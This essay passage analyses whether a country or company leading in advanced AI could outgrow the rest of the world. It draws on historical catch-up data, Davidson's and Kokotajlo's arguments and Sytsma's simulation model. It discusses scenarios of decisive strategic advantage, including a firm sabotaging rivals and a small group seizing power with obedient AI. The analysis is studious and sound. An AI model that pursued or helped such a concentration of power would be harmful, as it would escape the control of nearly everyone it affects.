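The United States kept its lead in nuclear weapons long after it lost its monopoly. In 1960 it still had more than ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, which overtook it only in the late 1970s. But a state that can destroy a few of its enemy's cities is hard to coerce, even when it is behind 10:1. Limited diffusion was therefore enough to constrain the leader a lot, because the follower did not need parity to be safe. Nuclear weapons are unusual in this respect, since a small steel or software industry gives a follower no such protection.

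### Which countries caught up

Whole economies are harder to copy than bombs, but several countries have done it. The table shows the leader's lead per person, using Bairoch's manufacturing figures in the first row and Maddison's income figures in the others. The last column shows how much the catch-up rate d must have exceeded the scale advantage e in the two-actor equation to produce the change in the lead.

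| Follower and leader | Period | Ratio at start | Ratio at end | d − e, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Britain | 1860–1913 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 3.0% |
| Japan and the US | 1950–1990 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 5.1% |
| South Korea and the US | 1950–2008 | 11 | 1.6 | 2.8% |
| China and the US | 1978–2008 | 19 | 4.6 | 2.2% |

The leader in Buterin's example grows from 2 to 2.02 in a year and has a scale advantage of 1.4 per cent. All these followers had enough diffusion, or something with the same effect, to outweigh whatever scale advantage their leader had by at least two percentage points. Over the same decades, the American share of world output fell from 27 per cent in 1950 to 19 per cent in 2008.

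The table is biased because it lists only countries that succeeded. The economist Lant Pritchett looked at the rest in "Divergence, Big Time" (1997). Nobody had measured incomes in most poor countries in 1870, so he estimated the least that people could have lived on. He argued that a population with less than about 250 dollars per head a year, in 1985 prices, could not have fed itself well enough to survive. The richest countries then had around 2,000 dollars per head, so they were at most about nine times as rich as the poorest. By 1990 the ratio was 45. Most of the world fell further behind the leader over this period, even though trains, telegraphs and textbooks spread almost everywhere.

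That began to change around the end of the century. In "Converging to Convergence" (2021), Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You found that the gaps between poorer and richer countries widened at 0.5 per cent a year between 1985 and 1995, and narrowed at 0.7 per cent a year between 2005 and 2015. These rates are comparable to d − e in the table, and they are small. At 0.7 per cent a year, the logarithm of the lead ratio takes 99 years to halve. In "The New Era of Unconditional Convergence" (2021), Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian also found convergence. They reported that middle-income countries had been growing faster than rich ones since the 1980s, so there was no general middle-income trap.

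Daron Acemoglu and Carlos Molina replied to Kremer and his colleagues that such comparisons mix up how fast countries approach their own long-run level of income with how much those levels differ. Once they allowed each country its own level, they found no great change in the speed of convergence. This is a serious objection to an account of what makes countries grow, but it matters less here, where the question is whether the lead narrowed, whatever the reason. The more worrying challenge is that convergence may already have stopped. The World Bank reported in "The Great Reversal" (2024) that income per head in half of the 75 countries eligible for its cheapest loans had grown more slowly since 2020 than in the rich world.

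### Arriving early, spreading thinly

Pritchett's result is puzzling if technology spreads as easily as the water frame did. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated in 2010 that countries had adopted fifteen major technologies, from steamships to the internet, an average of 45 years after invention, with shorter delays for newer ones. In "If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?" (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri asked why incomes diverged while these delays were shrinking.

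They separated the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country, from penetration, how widely people there eventually use it relative to the size of the economy. Ordinary adoption statistics combine the two. A longer lag shifts the adoption curve to the right and lower penetration shifts it down, so they could distinguish the two using data on how usage grows over time. Across 25 technologies, they found that lags in poor and rich countries had converged over two centuries, while penetration had diverged. When they put both trends into a growth model, it reproduced about four-fifths of the divergence in incomes between Western countries and the rest of the world since 1820.

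A telephone exchange in the capital counts as the telephone's arrival in a country, but it does little for a farmer who lives a hundred miles from the nearest line. Nelson and Phelps's model has only one gap, between the best technology known and the technology in use. Comin and Mestieri's result suggests that policies which speed up a technology's first arrival can leave most of that gap in place.

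The same lag leaves a follower further behind when growth is faster. If a follower does everything its leader does, but 45 years later, and both grow at 2 per cent a year, the leader is always about two and a half times as rich. At 10 per cent growth, a 45-year lag would make the leader about 73 times as rich. To keep the original ratio, the lag would have to fall to about nine years. Lags have fallen, but they may not keep falling as fast as growth speeds up.

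### Firms that pull away

There are signs that diffusion among firms has recently weakened. "The Best versus the Rest" (2016), an OECD paper by Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal, compares the most productive 5 per cent of firms in each industry with all the others, across 24 countries. It reports that from 2001 to 2013 output per worker at the top firms grew by 2.8 per cent a year in manufacturing and 3.6 per cent in services, while at the other firms it grew by about half a per cent a year. Over twelve years, that adds up to a rise of roughly 40 to 50 per cent at the top firms and about 6 per cent at the others.

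The top 5 per cent are not the same firms each year, so Andrews and his colleagues measured a gap between two groups more than the progress of particular leaders. Their database covers small firms poorly. A firm with little competition can also look productive because it charges more. They tried to correct for prices and still found a widening gap, especially in services, but the correction relies on estimates of each firm's costs. Their most direct evidence on diffusion is that firms below the frontier were catching up more slowly than before.

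A widening gap could mean that followers learn less or that leaders gain more from their size. In the two-actor equation, a lower d and a higher e have the same effect on the ratio. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates tried to tell such causes apart in "What Happened to US Business Dynamism?" (2023). Since about 1980, American industry has become more concentrated, profits have risen as a share of income while wages have fallen, new firms have become rarer, and workers have changed employers less often. Akcigit and Ates looked for one cause that could explain all these changes.

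In the model, each industry has a leader and a follower, separated by a varying number of technological steps. Both can advance by doing research, and a newcomer can replace the follower. The follower also sometimes catches up in a single jump by learning from the leader, and the rate of these jumps measures diffusion. When the jumps become rarer, more industries end up with a leader far in front, which raises the leader's profits and lowers the share of income that goes to labour. Firms also put less effort into research, because distant followers and would-be newcomers see little chance of winning, and a leader far ahead faces little threat.

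Akcigit and Ates set the model to match the American economy of 1980, then changed four things over the next three decades: taxes on profits, research subsidies, the cost of starting a firm, and the rate of diffusion. They chose the size of the changes so that the model followed the observed trends, then held each factor in turn at its 1980 level to measure its effect. Without the fall in diffusion, most of the decline in dynamism disappeared. The other three factors each explained much less, and some moved part of the model's results in the opposite direction from the data. For instance, research subsidies and lower taxes encourage investment, so they are poor explanations for a lack of new firms.

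Nobody observes the rate of diffusion directly. Researchers infer it by choosing the rate that makes the model fit, so the result is reliable only if the model accounts for other possible causes. Hugo Hopenhayn, Julian Neira and Rish Singhania attribute most of the decline in new firms to slower growth of the labour force. Philippe Aghion and his colleagues, in "A Theory of Falling Growth and Rising Rents" (2023), attribute rising concentration to information technology, which has made it cheaper for efficient firms to manage many lines of business. That is a fall in the costs of size, the other brake that Buterin believes is failing. Both explanations could be true, and Kwon and colleagues' evidence on corporate assets can't be used to distinguish between them.

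Akcigit and Ates offer some direct evidence. The 1 per cent of firms with the largest stocks of patents registered about a third of new American patents in the early 1980s and about half by the 2010s. The biggest firms also bought a growing share of the patents that others sold. This makes weaker diffusion more believable, since a large stock of patents can keep competitors out of a whole area, but it could also mean that the best research now takes place in big firms. Their account remains the best support for Buterin's claim that diffusion is getting weaker, but it covers only the United States and doesn't explain why followers stopped learning.

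### Leaks, licences and hard work

Leads in a single technology have often been short. France had the water frame within ten years of Britain, and the Soviet Union had the atomic bomb within about four years of the United States. Leads across a whole economy last for generations because the leader goes on inventing while others copy. Britain, for example, stayed ahead of the United States in manufacturing output per head until after 1900. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues from the Spanish conquests in the Americas that a four-year lead may still be enough for conquest.

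The Cold War allows a rough comparison between leakage and openness. From the late 1940s the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom, but the controls leaked. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) describes how American analysts discovered in 1987 that Soviet submarines had quieter propellers than Soviet industry had previously been able to make. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, both from allied countries, had sold the Soviet Union the milling machines to make them. Still, ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* judges that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", and Weldon reports evidence that the controls were one of many things that held back productivity in the Soviet bloc.

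On Maddison's figures, Soviet income per head was 30 per cent of the American level in 1950, 36 per cent in 1973 and 30 per cent again in 1990. Japan's rose from 20 per cent to 81 per cent over the same period. The Soviet Union had excellent spies, good scientists and a government desperate to catch up, but Japanese companies were allowed to buy foreign licences by the thousand, send engineers on factory tours and sell their products to American customers. The firm that became Sony, for example, paid Western Electric 25,000 dollars for the right to make transistors. Central planning must explain much of the difference, since it wasted what the spies brought home. But leakage seems to work best for a narrow target on which a state can concentrate, like a bomb, and much less well for the thousands of small improvements that make an economy rich.

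Catching up took a country's own effort as well as the leader's permission. The Philippines was an American ally with privileged access to the American market, and in 1950 it was slightly richer than South Korea. By 2008 South Korea was more than six times as rich. Its government had pushed firms to export, and engineers from its new steelworks at Pohang had trained in the mills of the Japanese companies that helped to build it. China's rise after 1978 also combined foreign partners with heavy investment of its own, and its government obtained some of the technology by making foreign companies share it as a condition of doing business there.

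Cutting off a capable follower can even increase its own research efforts. Weldon cites research on American restrictions on exports to China in the 2000s and 2010s. Imports of the restricted goods fell at first, as intended, but the affected Chinese firms then spent more on research and obtained more patents.

The past supports Buterin's claim about diffusion better than his claim about openness. Workers who changed employers broke the law and ended Britain's monopoly on the water frame, and spies shortened America's monopoly on the atomic bomb, but the largest postwar catch-ups mostly had the leader's consent. The United States wanted Japan and South Korea to be strong because it had a rival, and a leader with no rival left would have less reason to let other countries catch up.

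## Whether one country or company could outgrow the rest after advanced AI

South Korea and China narrowed the gap with leading economies that grew by a few per cent a year and could not produce more workers by spending money. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any job a human can, would let a leading economy grow faster and add workers by spending money. In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AGI could then outgrow all the others combined without attacking anyone. He thinks this could give it a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination.

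### Why growth might speed up

Today a country can reinvest its output to get more machines, but it can get more workers this way only very slowly, if at all. After a while, the extra machines have nobody to run them. With AGI, the country could also buy chips and robots that do the work of people. More output would then buy more labour, which would produce more output.

This loop speeds up growth, but on its own it keeps growth proportional to size. A country with twice as many machines and AI workers as another produces twice as much and grows at the same percentage rate. The rate rises with size only if technology also improves, which it probably would, since some of the AI workers would do research. If technology gets 21 per cent better every time output doubles, the growth rate also rises by 21 per cent with each doubling. This is the growth law with p at 1.28, as in Buterin's example.

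Davidson illustrates the argument with a stronger advantage of size. His curve is

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k Y0 t)

where Y0 is a country's starting output and k is a constant. This is the solution of dY/dt = kY², so p is 2, and a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. If the leader starts at twice the follower's size and grows at 3 per cent, the lead ratio is 2.4 after ten years, 3.5 after twenty, 11 after thirty and about 100 after thirty-three. Four months later the leader's output becomes infinite.

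No economy could follow the curve to the end, but Davidson's argument requires only a period of very fast growth. At 3 per cent a year, a country whose output is 50 per cent larger than another's is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same path, it stays 14 years ahead, but the ratio between their outputs widens as growth speeds up. Once output doubles every two years, the leader is seven doublings ahead. Its output is then 128 times the follower's and makes up over 99 per cent of their combined output. Davidson thinks technology might eventually allow output to double in weeks. He also notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much, and if they are right, the argument doesn't apply.

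### From half of the world's output to nearly all of it

The curve describes countries that grow alone. Countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy, so their growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the countries that produce the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

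AGI itself might lift a leading country past half of world output. If American output tripled relative to everyone else's, much as Britain's share did between 1700 and 1870, the United States would have about half of the total. Davidson calculates that an eightfold rise, like the one he credits to industrialising Britain, would take it to about 70 per cent.

A group of allies could also act as one bloc. According to Davidson, the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. The shares he gives for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 per cent, so the bloc would lose its majority if Australia left. A bare majority is also a short head start, since at 3 per cent growth a bloc with 51 per cent of output is only about 16 months ahead of one with 49 per cent. For that lead to amount to seven doublings, output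 would have to double about every ten weeks.

No country can make everything it needs. The most advanced chips require machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of what remained, and its output would soon recover if it doubled every year or even every week. The leader could also reduce its reliance on trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

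He assumes that both sides lose the same share of their output. If a leader with 60 per cent of world output lost two-thirds of it, while the others lost only half of theirs, the two sides would end up with equal output. A follower that controls something essential may therefore have more power than its size suggests.

Davidson also considers whether outgrowing the world would set a dangerous precedent. Suppose 100 people own equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them band together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold the winners together, that AI might help them make binding promises, and that a government can stop part of its own country from breaking away. The last reply applies to a single country but not to a group of allies, which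 has the easiest route to a majority.

### Whether copying could keep pace

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection, because a leader must discover each technology while the others only have to copy it. He notes that OpenAI made similar models much easier to build just by announcing its o1 model. Customers of an AI service can train their own models on its output, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

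Trade would spread the technology further. AGI would give the leading country plenty of cognitive labour, but most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers are in other countries. In Davidson's example, American AI systems guide German workers in building robots in existing German factories, and those robots then build the next generation there. American AI firms would compete to make such deals. For the US to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to forbid many of these deals, which would make the country poorer for a time in exchange for a larger share of future output.

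Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether it would make that effort. He thinks the most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their existing export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power and ran the country with obedient AI might also try. Like Buterin, Davidson thinks the spread of technology is the main thing that keeps one actor from outgrowing the rest, but he expects it to continue unless somebody works hard to stop it, whereas Buterin thinks closed products are already stopping it.

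Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the leader might not need a special effort to keep its technology from spreading. Leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If AI lets a country advance 100 times as fast as today, while foreign engineers take as long as ever to understand its products, each product will be obsolete before they can copy it. Kokotajlo also expects fewer leaks, because AI systems in a data centre would replace the people who know the secrets and can change jobs or take bribes.

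In the two-actor equation, his claim means that the scale advantage, e, rises a hundredfold while the catch-up rate, d, stays the same. Without diffusion, the lead in Buterin's example would then grow from 2:1 to 4:1 in six months instead of 49 years, and reach 16:1 six months later. A catch-up rate of 2 per cent a year, which was enough to close the original gap, would make almost no difference.

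Davidson answered that copying is also research, so AI should speed up copying about as much as invention, and the copier has a finished product to learn from. This is plausible if both sides have similar AI, in which case e and d rise together. But Kokotajlo had in mind a period when one country has superintelligence and the others are months behind. Davidson accepted that a six-month gap could then be enormous. He guessed that it might equal having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and agreed that German firms using the weaker AI might well copy too slowly.

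Davidson still expected followers to get another chance. The rapid improvement of AI software would eventually end, and the followers would obtain AI about as good as the leader's. If building a new industrial economy took many more years, they could catch up in that time. Kokotajlo expects software and industry to take off at nearly the same time, so that the leader would own over half of the useful machines before the others had comparable AI. Davidson agreed that such a leader could outgrow the rest of the world. They still disagree mostly about how fast robots and factories can multiply, and both are guessing about that.

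They also disagree about how much bargaining power established firms would have. Davidson thinks a company like ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo expects a superintelligent customer to find a way around ASML, for instance by outbidding it for its suppliers, or to sabotage the runner-up so that ASML gains nothing by waiting.

### How long a lead has to be

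In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if progress stayed gradual. He supposed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He thought that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about a decade. If a 30-year lead was enough at the old speed, a lead of four months to three years should be enough at the new one, and technology companies often have leads of that length. He put the chance that a single project could gain such an advantage at 30 per cent or more.

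Kokotajlo argued that a project can stay ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined, which critics of such scenarios usually say is impossible. The project can read everything the others publish and add its own secret discoveries, so it always knows more than anyone else.

A few months later he found a mistake in the argument. He had measured the lead sometimes in ideas and sometimes in time. Suppose a leader has 100 secret ideas and its follower gains 100 ideas a year, which puts the leader a year ahead. If progress becomes ten times as fast for everyone, the same 100 ideas put it only five weeks ahead. To remain a year ahead, the leader needs 1,000 secret ideas.

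A leader that makes all its discoveries itself pulls further ahead automatically, because its research speeds up before the follower's does. Kokotajlo compares the two to cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays the same. If nine-tenths of the leader's ideas come from public research, however, that research speeds up the follower too, and the lead in time shrinks. Likewise, Davidson's countries stay 14 years apart only if neither learns from the other. Openness therefore matters more than Kokotajlo first allowed, because the more of its progress a leader takes from public research, the harder it is to keep a lead.

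Kokotajlo kept the other steps of the argument and still thought a company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start would probably gain a decisive advantage. His historical premise is open to question, though. One critic noted that if the Germany of 1939 had been sent back to 1910, it would have lost the trade and supplies its army depended on.

Even a very large economic lead may not bring control. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson admitted that he had overlooked this. A country far enough ahead in technology might learn to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons, but that is a separate assumption, and premise 6 of Buterin's argument depends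 on it.

### Resources in space

Davidson's other route to dominance is to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the remainder would have over 99.9 per cent of all the energy in use. Davidson is unsure whether reaching space resources first would bring a large advantage. If countries claimed resources in space in proportion to their output, their shares would stay the same.

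Dividing space in proportion to economic output could still make a temporary lead much harder to reverse. Suppose a country has 90 per cent of world output when technology reaches its limits. On Earth, the others would eventually learn everything it knew and catch up. If the leader had meanwhile claimed 90 per cent of the solar system, the others would have only the remaining tenth, even after learning everything the leader knew. Sharing knowledge wouldn't close that gap, because two countries can't collect the same sunlight.

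### One company against the world

One company would need to start with a monopoly on the best AI. Davidson suggests a company might be the first to automate AI research, then use its lead to buy most of the world's AI chips, lobby for favourable rules or sabotage competitors. It would then control nearly all cognitive labour, since AI would do far more thinking than people.

A company with the best AI would still have few machines. Davidson values the world's physical capital at about 400 trillion dollars, so even a company that spent a trillion dollars a year could buy only a tiny part of it. The company would have to build robots and factories that make more of themselves before a rival developed equally good AI. In Davidson's example, it acquires a trillion dollars' worth with nine months left before a rival catches up. If this capital doubles every month, it is worth 512 trillion dollars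 at the end, more than everybody else's.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Davidson estimates that it would be about a year just after AGI, so the trillion would grow to only 1.7 trillion in nine months. He later decided he should have considered the more capable AI that would exist once AI systems had finished rapidly improving their own software. The scenario he then found most plausible had a lead of about six months, 250 billion dollars of capital and a doubling time that starts at about a month and gets shorter. To pass 400 trillion during that lead, the capital would have to double every 17 days on average. He still thinks this probably wouldn't happen, though he is less confident than before.

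A company has an advantage over a country in that it decides as one actor and can refuse sales that would help others catch up, while a country's firms compete to make those sales. But the Forethought essay also assumes that no government steps in, and a government would have strong reasons to stop a private firm from acquiring so much industrial and potentially military power.

### Gaps that feed one another

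Davidson and Kokotajlo discuss several feedbacks at once, and their combined effect is hard to work out without mathematics. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report by the economist Tobias Sytsma for the research organisation RAND, models a leading and a following bloc that both use AGI. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a regime in which economic feedback makes an early lead widen by itself. He leaves open whether the leader would use its wealth to control anyone.

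The model follows three gaps between the blocs. Δx is the gap in the quality of technology, Δz the gap in deployment (how much work AI does in each economy), and Δh the gap in hardware such as chips and data centres. Each is the logarithm of a ratio, like ln r in the two-actor equation. After any initial head start has ended, they change according to

dΔx/dt = λx Δx + β min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = λz Δz + ρ Δx − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0)

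dΔh/dt = λh Δh + μ Δy

The three λs are the rates at which the gaps grow by themselves, and they are negative when the gaps shrink. λx corresponds to e − d in the two-actor equation, so it is negative when diffusion outweighs the leader's research advantage. The other terms link the gaps. β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI, ρ measures how strongly better technology increases that use, and μ measures how much of the income gap, Δy, turns into extra hardware. The τ term holds deployment back when there isn't enough hardware to run it.

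In the two-actor equation, a lead always narrows if e − d is negative. In Sytsma's model it may not. If hardware is plentiful and both λx and λz are negative, the gaps still widen whenever

βρ > λx λz

Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink by 20 per cent a year without feedback between them, which makes the right side 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the gaps halve about every seven years. If both are 0.3, the left side is 0.09 and the gaps double about every seven years. In the second case, better technology leads to wider use, and wider use improves the technology, faster than diffusion can close either gap.

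With the second feedback, the follower therefore needs much more diffusion than the simple threshold suggests. If β and ρ are 0.3 and λz is −0.2, the technology gap would have to close by itself at more than 45 per cent a year before the lead began to narrow. As a loose comparison, Japan's catch-up, the fastest in the historical table, had a net rate of about 5 per cent, though that figure describes incomes across a whole economy and not AI technology.

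A shortage of hardware limits how widely the leader can use its AI, but it doesn't always help the follower. The leader can spend its higher income on more hardware, which lets it use more AI and learn more from it. If capital adjusts quickly, the gaps then widen when

βμ > λx (λh + μ)

With λx and λh both at −0.2, this requires β to be above 0.6 if μ is 0.05, but only above 0.2 if μ is 0.1. A leader that puts more of its extra income into hardware can therefore use the bottleneck to hold back its rivals. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the divergence in income but can't prevent it.

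### How often the leader ran away

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times.

| Parameter | Range | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|
| λx, technology gap | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research loses its value; estimates of AI speeding up AI research |
| λz, deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
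| λh, hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time taken to build chip factories and data centres |
| β, learning from use | 0 to 1 | Assumption |
| ρ, better technology to wider use | 0 to 1 | Assumption |
| μ, income to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | Cloud spending today; wartime mobilisation |
| τ, effect of hardware shortage | 0.1 to 0.9 | Assumption |

Each run also gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which outside advantages widened each gap by up to 1 a year. With average draws, a two-year head start and fast investment, the leader's income is about seven times the follower's when the head start ends, before any feedback.

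The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 2,024 runs, or 50.6 per cent. At that ratio, a leader spending a tenth of its income on hardware spends as much in one year as the follower earns in ten. In another 28 per cent of runs, the gap was widening but had not reached 100:1, and the leader ended up on average only about 30 per cent richer. The remaining 21 per cent converged. The share reaching 100:1 ranged from 39 per cent, with a three-month head start and slow investment, to 62 per cent, with a two-year head start and fast investment. The length of the head start had little effect on how many runs converged.

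These percentages depend most on the range chosen for λx, and they are not probabilities. Five-eighths of that range is above zero, where the technology gap reinforces itself, and in this model every such run eventually diverges, whatever the other parameters. These runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached 100:1. In the other 82, the main cause was the reinvestment of income in hardware (80 runs) or the feedback between technology and deployment (2 runs). When diffusion outweighed the technology gap's self-reinforcement, only about one run in eighteen reached 100:1 within 20 years, and more than half converged.

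The upper limit for λx is particularly uncertain. Sytsma starts from estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. He assumes that automated research would make this four times as fast, adding three times the current rate. He also assumes that half of the extra progress would matter for technology in general, and that a quarter of that half would stay with the leader. Multiplying 1.4, 3, 0.5 and 0.25 gives an upper limit of about 0.5.

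But this calculation gives a constant difference between the two blocs' growth rates, while λx multiplies the gap, so the difference keeps growing as the gap widens. The two methods give the same result only when Δx is 1, which is a ratio of about 2.7. A constant difference would also disappear once the follower automated its own research, whereas a positive λx lasts for the whole simulation. The most common route to 100:1 therefore has the weakest empirical basis.

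### Acting early and acting late

Sytsma then tested two sets of measures that a follower could take once the leader was five times as rich. Denial restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, limits its ability to build more hardware and slows its research. Containment uses standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets, so that the leader earns and learns less from its use. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each set, at three strengths, prevented the 100:1 gap by year 20.

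| | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, technology gap feeds on itself | 3.0 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| Containment, technology gap feeds on itself | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Denial, other causes | 30.1 | 67.5 | 92.8 |
| Containment, other causes | 9.6 | 14.5 | 19.3 |

Even strong denial, when it failed to prevent the 100:1 gap, delayed it by only 1.3 years on average in runs where the technology gap was self-reinforcing, compared with almost seven years in the other runs. The self-reinforcing runs also reached 100:1 sooner, after about ten years on average, so the follower had less time to notice.

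Acting before the leader was five times as rich helped most in the fast cases. In those cases, strong denial prevented the 100:1 gap about a quarter of the time if it began early enough, and the chance fell quickly with delay. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength whatever the cause of divergence. His results support this less well for the slower cases, where strong denial worked about as well when it began at somewhat larger gaps, and where increasing its strength raised the share of extreme outcomes prevented from 30 to 93 per cent.

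The measures did poorly against self-reinforcing technology partly because they were small. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06. If λx is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.50, this makes it negative in 12 per cent of cases, close to the 11.5 per cent in the table. Measures that lowered λx by 0.3 would presumably do far better, but nobody knows whether such measures exist.

It is also unclear how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could deny the leader chips, unless the follower controlled something the leader couldn't replace. Neither set of measures involves sharing the leader's technology, which is what Buterin proposes. In the equations, though, a lower λx could mean either that the leader's research slows down or that more of it reaches the follower. Openness that closed the gap by an extra 6 percentage points a year would lower λx as much as strong denial would.

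### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that AI substitutes perfectly for human labour. If it doesn't, each additional AI worker adds less while people still do a large part of the work. When AI and people contribute equally, 10 per cent more AI raises their combined contribution by only about 5 per cent. He shows that imperfect substitution weakens the feedback from deployment, but less so as AI takes over, so a decisive economic advantage remains possible. This holds if AI can eventually replace most human work. If some tasks always need a person, such as approving every important decision, each increase in AI adds less than the last, and human labour comes to limit growth.

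Sytsma's model also keeps its parameters constant however wide the gaps become. Sytsma acknowledges that followers might learn faster when they are further behind, as in Nelson and Phelps's model, and that the gap would then settle at some very large but finite size. The model omits alliances, government responses and trade between the blocs, although Davidson considers trade the main channel of diffusion. It also assumes that everyone's AI does what its owners want. Sytsma therefore presents the results as conditions under which a lead would widen, not as a forecast.

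Sources also disagree about whether a lead in AI would last. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", according to which automated AI research would make any gap grow ever faster, so that even a small lead could become insurmountable. This amounts to assuming a positive λx. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises policymakers for taking a lasting lead for granted, and cites falling costs and the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models. This evidence comes from a time when people still do most AI research, so it bears only indirectly on what happens after automation.

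Another simulation suggests that automation could even favour the country that is behind. In *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), the United States' better infrastructure and more mature technology keep it steadily ahead of China as long as AI mainly assists human workers. Once AI systems produce goods and services independently, growth depends more on how many of them a country has and how capable they are, and China could catch up. This result assumes that China's AI systems will keep increasing quickly in number and capability.

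*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines what happens when the leader slows down. The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and, only while it is behind, through diffusion from the leader. Diffusion determines how long catching up takes, and the leader stays ahead only if it moves fast enough. A country that slows down alone therefore risks losing its lead to a rival that doesn't.

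## Scale and diffusion in the AI industry so far

Sytsma had to guess many of the numbers in his simulations because the economy they describe doesn't exist yet. But people have been measuring the models, chips and revenues of today's AI industry for about three years. Their figures give some idea of whether size has made AI laboratories grow faster so far, and of how quickly rivals learn what the leaders know.

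### Why a bigger laboratory might grow faster

Training a large AI model costs a great deal before anyone uses it, while answering each additional question costs very little. A laboratory with ten times as many users therefore pays a tenth as much per user for the same training. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had computing power, or compute, equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. About half of OpenAI's compute that year went into research and training, and the rest served around a billion users. The half used for research and training was probably larger than the total compute of SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models.

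This kind of advantage fades with size only if the fixed cost stays the same, and training has become much more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of four to five each year, though data on closed models have been scarce since early 2025. Chips get cheaper too slowly to offset this growth. A laboratory whose revenue can't keep up has to find investors, settle for an older kind of model or drop out.

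In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), the economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued from this cost structure that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, meaning that one producer can supply the market more cheaply than two. If training a model costs 10 billion dollars, two laboratories with equally good models spend 20 billion to serve customers whom one could have served for 10 billion. Once both have paid, each can win the other's customers by cutting its price towards the small cost of running the model, and then neither earns its 10 billion back. Vipra and Korinek expected this only at the frontier, with plenty of competition among less capable models.

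In their second paper, "Concentrating Intelligence" (2025), Korinek and Vipra asked whether the fierce competition among the leading laboratories would last. They found economies of scale in the use of chips, data and talent, and economies of scope, since the same model can write code, translate and answer customers' letters. They worried that the market could tip, with one company's advantage reinforcing itself until the others couldn't recover. They also worried that companies which also own chips or cloud services could use their strength in one market to win another. The competition they describe means that something has held these tendencies back so far. Part of the reason may be that models go out of date within months, so a leader has to win its position again with every generation.

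Learning from users could also tip the market toward a single developer. Users' questions and corrections help a developer find and fix its model's failures, and a better model attracts more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates this "data flywheel" and varies its strength fivefold to find when a competitive oligopoly turns into a monopoly. The simulation shows that the outcome depends on the flywheel's strength, but it doesn't measure that strength at any real laboratory.

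AI could also speed up AI research, and this advantage is the most likely to persist however large a company grows, because better models would help to produce better ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month. This figure is in effect self-reported, since only OpenAI knows what its staff use. It also measures usage, which may be a poor guide to what the researchers discover. Growth at this rate can't continue for long, because a year of monthly doublings would multiply the value of that usage by 4,096.

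Laboratories sell many of these tools, so outsiders' research speeds up too. In August 2026, a quarter of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4 per cent in April. A leading laboratory has this advantage to itself only when it uses models it hasn't released.

### Why a small gain in score can be worth a lot

Scaling laws seem to show that size brings diminishing returns. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured a language model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts the next word of a text. They found that it falls with the training compute C roughly as

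loss ∝ C^(−0.05)
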